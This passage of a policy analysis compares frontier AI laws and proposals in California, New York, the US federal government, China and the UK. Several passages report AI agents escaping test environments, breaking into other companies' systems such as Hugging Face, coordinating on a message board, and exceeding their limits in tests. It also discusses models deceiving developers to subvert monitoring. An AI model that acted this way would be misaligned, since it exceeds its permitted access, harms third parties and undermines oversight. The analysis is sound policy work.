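Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if a smaller, specialised model turned out to be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

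Newsom's point about size is fair. Training even the largest version of ESM3, a protein-design model, took about a hundredth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold. But his first objection is a reason to cover more models, while his second is a reason to cover fewer. The second resembles Martin Ebers's criticism of the AI Act, and both are weaker for cyberattacks and weapons, the main risks the bill addressed.

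He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and asked for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. Critics of speculative regulation can cite the veto as support for requiring better evidence, but not for the view that only demonstrated harms justify a law.

### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading researchers to help the state write workable rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. In June 2025 it published its final report on policy for "frontier" AI, the usual American term for the most advanced models.

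The group took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models without fear of being sued, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of incidents. It considered training computation a useful first filter for deciding which models to cover, but wanted legislators to use other measures as well. It also noted that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months since its draft.

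These recommendations would produce evidence without requiring legislators to agree on the size of the risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53, which California passed that September, as an attempt to turn the recommendations into law.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he had vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), to give SB 53 its formal name, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

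- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

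The numbers describe the size of the disaster that developers must try to prevent, so the duties apply even if no one has died. The legislature chose the numbers by compromise and could easily have chosen others. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the figure as 100 people and includes an audit requirement, starting in 2030, that the final law omits.

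How much speculation the California law allows depends on the words "foreseeable and material", which are about as vague as the "reasonably foreseeable" effects in the AI Act. The law is much more precise about which harms count. It excludes damage to rights or democracy, as well as some expensive accidents. If an AI agent wrote a faulty update like the CrowdStrike one that crashed millions of computers in 2024, the law would not count the harm, because the crash would not be a cyberattack and the agent would not have evaded anyone's control. If criminals used a model to steal $50,000 from each of 30,000 people, the total would be $1.5 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 30,000 separate incidents.

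The law also excludes harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in substantially similar form. This is close to the idea of marginal risk that Bommasani and his co-authors proposed in 2024. For example, a developer must consider whether its model can explain what a chemistry textbook leaves out, but not whether it can repeat what the textbook says.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimated that there are about five to eight such companies. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 therefore deals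 directly with unreleased models, whereas the AI Act largely exempts them while developers are testing them.

If a developer breaks these rules, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state has to show that the company failed to publish or report something, made a false statement, or didn't follow its own plan, but not that the model was dangerous. This makes the law easier to enforce than SB 1047 would have been, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. The fine is also small. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent.

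Newsom's two objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, which covers only very large models, regardless of how people use them. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more to him than how it selects models.

The escapes of 2026 reveal a gap in the reporting rules. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control or a theft of model parameters counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

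Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents' message board might qualify, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. Anthropic's break-ins probably would not, since the company found no attempt to hide anything. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. California could close this gap by requiring a report whenever a model gets into somebody else's computers without permission.

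### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the version that became law. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required a closer link between the developer and the harm than California did. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

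Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments in 2026. The final version adopts most of California's framework, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and the definition of catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It drops the original bill's ban on releasing a dangerous model. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

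California and New York both first considered banning unreasonable risk but settled on requiring disclosure. This suggests that legislators find it much easier to agree on reporting than on how much risk is acceptable. It doesn't prove that disclosure is the better policy, because companies lobbied against the stricter versions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature.

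### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

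The administration's AI task force has since met the six companies and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies' boards will also begin reviews in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

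The accord requires no evidence of danger, because the companies agreed to it. It has no legal penalty for missing a deadline. A company could still suffer for breaking its word, since the federal government is a large customer and can use other laws against firms that deceive the public. The audits may be useful, but the companies will hire the auditors, and an auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient.

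Trump has called existential risk from AI a hoax but still asked for outside auditors. So a government can want checks on advanced AI without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what a developer must do before the government intervenes.

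The **FRONTIER Act** relies mainly on disclosure. The July version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and its heavier duties depended on a company's spending on AI development over the previous three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold for a "large" developer at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in development spending. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety plan and pay for an independent audit every year.

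A spending test has an advantage over California's revenue test because a new company can spend billions on a powerful model before it has many customers. The bill's July version also let the government issue emergency orders against an imminent risk. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has since revised the bill, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until independent organisations had checked it and the government had approved it. Under a disclosure law, by contrast, the government has to find a reason to intervene. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, a statute would at least give companies a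 published standard and a procedure for appeal, which an informal arrangement may not.

The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, combines testing with liability. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because the tests come before internal use, the act would cover many models that the EU's rules may miss.

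The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision requires the least speculation of any in the proposals, because a claim arises only after a model has acted against someone. It would help a victim such as Hugging Face.

Another part of the SAFE AI Act depends much more on argument. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require them to keep a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Nobody has yet observed AI improving itself faster than people can supervise it. An agency that imposed such a limit would probably have to defend it in court, and the benzene case suggests that could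 be hard without figures or careful expert evidence.

The bill's sponsors make a more concrete case. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs points to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She promises civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger". The word "immediate" is a strict condition, which would suit an agent attacking a hospital today better than a model that might help somebody prepare a pathogen over the next year. For the pathogen case, the government would have to use its ordinary power to refuse release. Most of that ordinary regime would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

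### Will federal law replace the state laws?

No federal law displaces California's or New York's rules on frontier AI. Congress can override, or "preempt", state law, but a voluntary accord or an executive order alone cannot. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Earlier in 2026, members of Congress seemed likely to trade federal safety rules for an end to state ones. A draft called the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models and created federal duties on transparency and incident reporting. LawAI, a research institute, compares those duties to the ones in SB 53 and RAISE. The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state law to three specific functions. One supporter welcomed uniform standards in place of a patchwork of fifty state laws (Office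 of Congressman Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and another override of state AI laws in September.

None of the three proposals under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is also weaker for frontier AI than for other subjects, because New York copied most of California's law. A developer can satisfy both states' reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The complaint would be stronger if one state required a model to pass a test that another considered worthless.

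None of the three bills had passed either chamber. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that had left committee had reached the House floor. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version of the FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version.

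Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help the bills, but overriding a presidential veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### China and the United Kingdom

Chinese officials have used stronger language about extinction than most Western governments, but China's binding rules mainly concern what chatbots say. Since 2023, companies offering a public generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the service. Under a national standard, for example, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, and many of the forbidden answers are political. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency announced plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety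 standards for the whole life of an AI system, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. In the same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The essay has no legal force, and it is too early to tell whether the new standards will test for loss of control or mainly extend the rules on content.

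The United Kingdom has studied extreme risks more than it has legislated on them. Its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left existing regulators to apply general principles in their own fields, so the medicines regulator deals with medical AI and the financial regulator with AI in banks. In July 2024 a new government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. The AI Security Institute tests these models with the companies' cooperation and has no power to block a release. This arrangement produces good evidence, including the tests in which Mythos 5 exceeded its limits, without requiring anyone to decide first how dangerous the models are. But a company can withdraw its cooperation, and may be most tempted to when it expects a bad result.

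### What the government has to show

California's and New York's laws don't depend on any view about extinction. Once a foreseeable risk passes 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, a developer's duties don't increase with the size of the imagined disaster. This protects the states from Pascal's mugging, since nobody can justify stricter rules simply by describing a worse catastrophe. People who regard extinction as far worse than any other disaster will see this as a flaw, because a risk to 60 people carries the same duties as a risk to all of humanity.

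The White House accord, the disclosure duties in the FRONTIER Act and the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act don't depend on a view about extinction either. Prior approval requires officials to judge how much risk is acceptable, though they could base that judgement on a model's measured ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities come closest to requiring a forecast of whether people will keep control of AI.

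| Law or proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Evidence required | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safeguards, audits, ability to shut down; no release at unreasonable risk | An unreasonable risk of critical harm; actual harm or an imminent threat for the largest fines | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
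| SB 53, California (in force) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | A missing report, a false statement or a broken plan | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Same thresholds as California | Similar to California, with incident reports in 72 hours | A breach of the duties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
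| White House accord | Signature by six companies | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal controls | None | None in law |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | 10^26 operations in the July version, with tiers by spending | Disclosure, incident reports and independent audits | An imminent risk for emergency orders in the July version | Penalties and emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Planned release of an advanced model | Obtain approval first | The developer must satisfy the government before release | Refusal of approval |
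| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Government testing and safety standards | Failure to meet standards or unacceptable danger; "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders; actual harm for liability | Civil penalties, blocked release, damages |
| China's rules on generative AI | A public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | Test results, mainly on content | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
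| United Kingdom | No general trigger for advanced models | Voluntary testing | None for voluntary tests | None for refusing a test |
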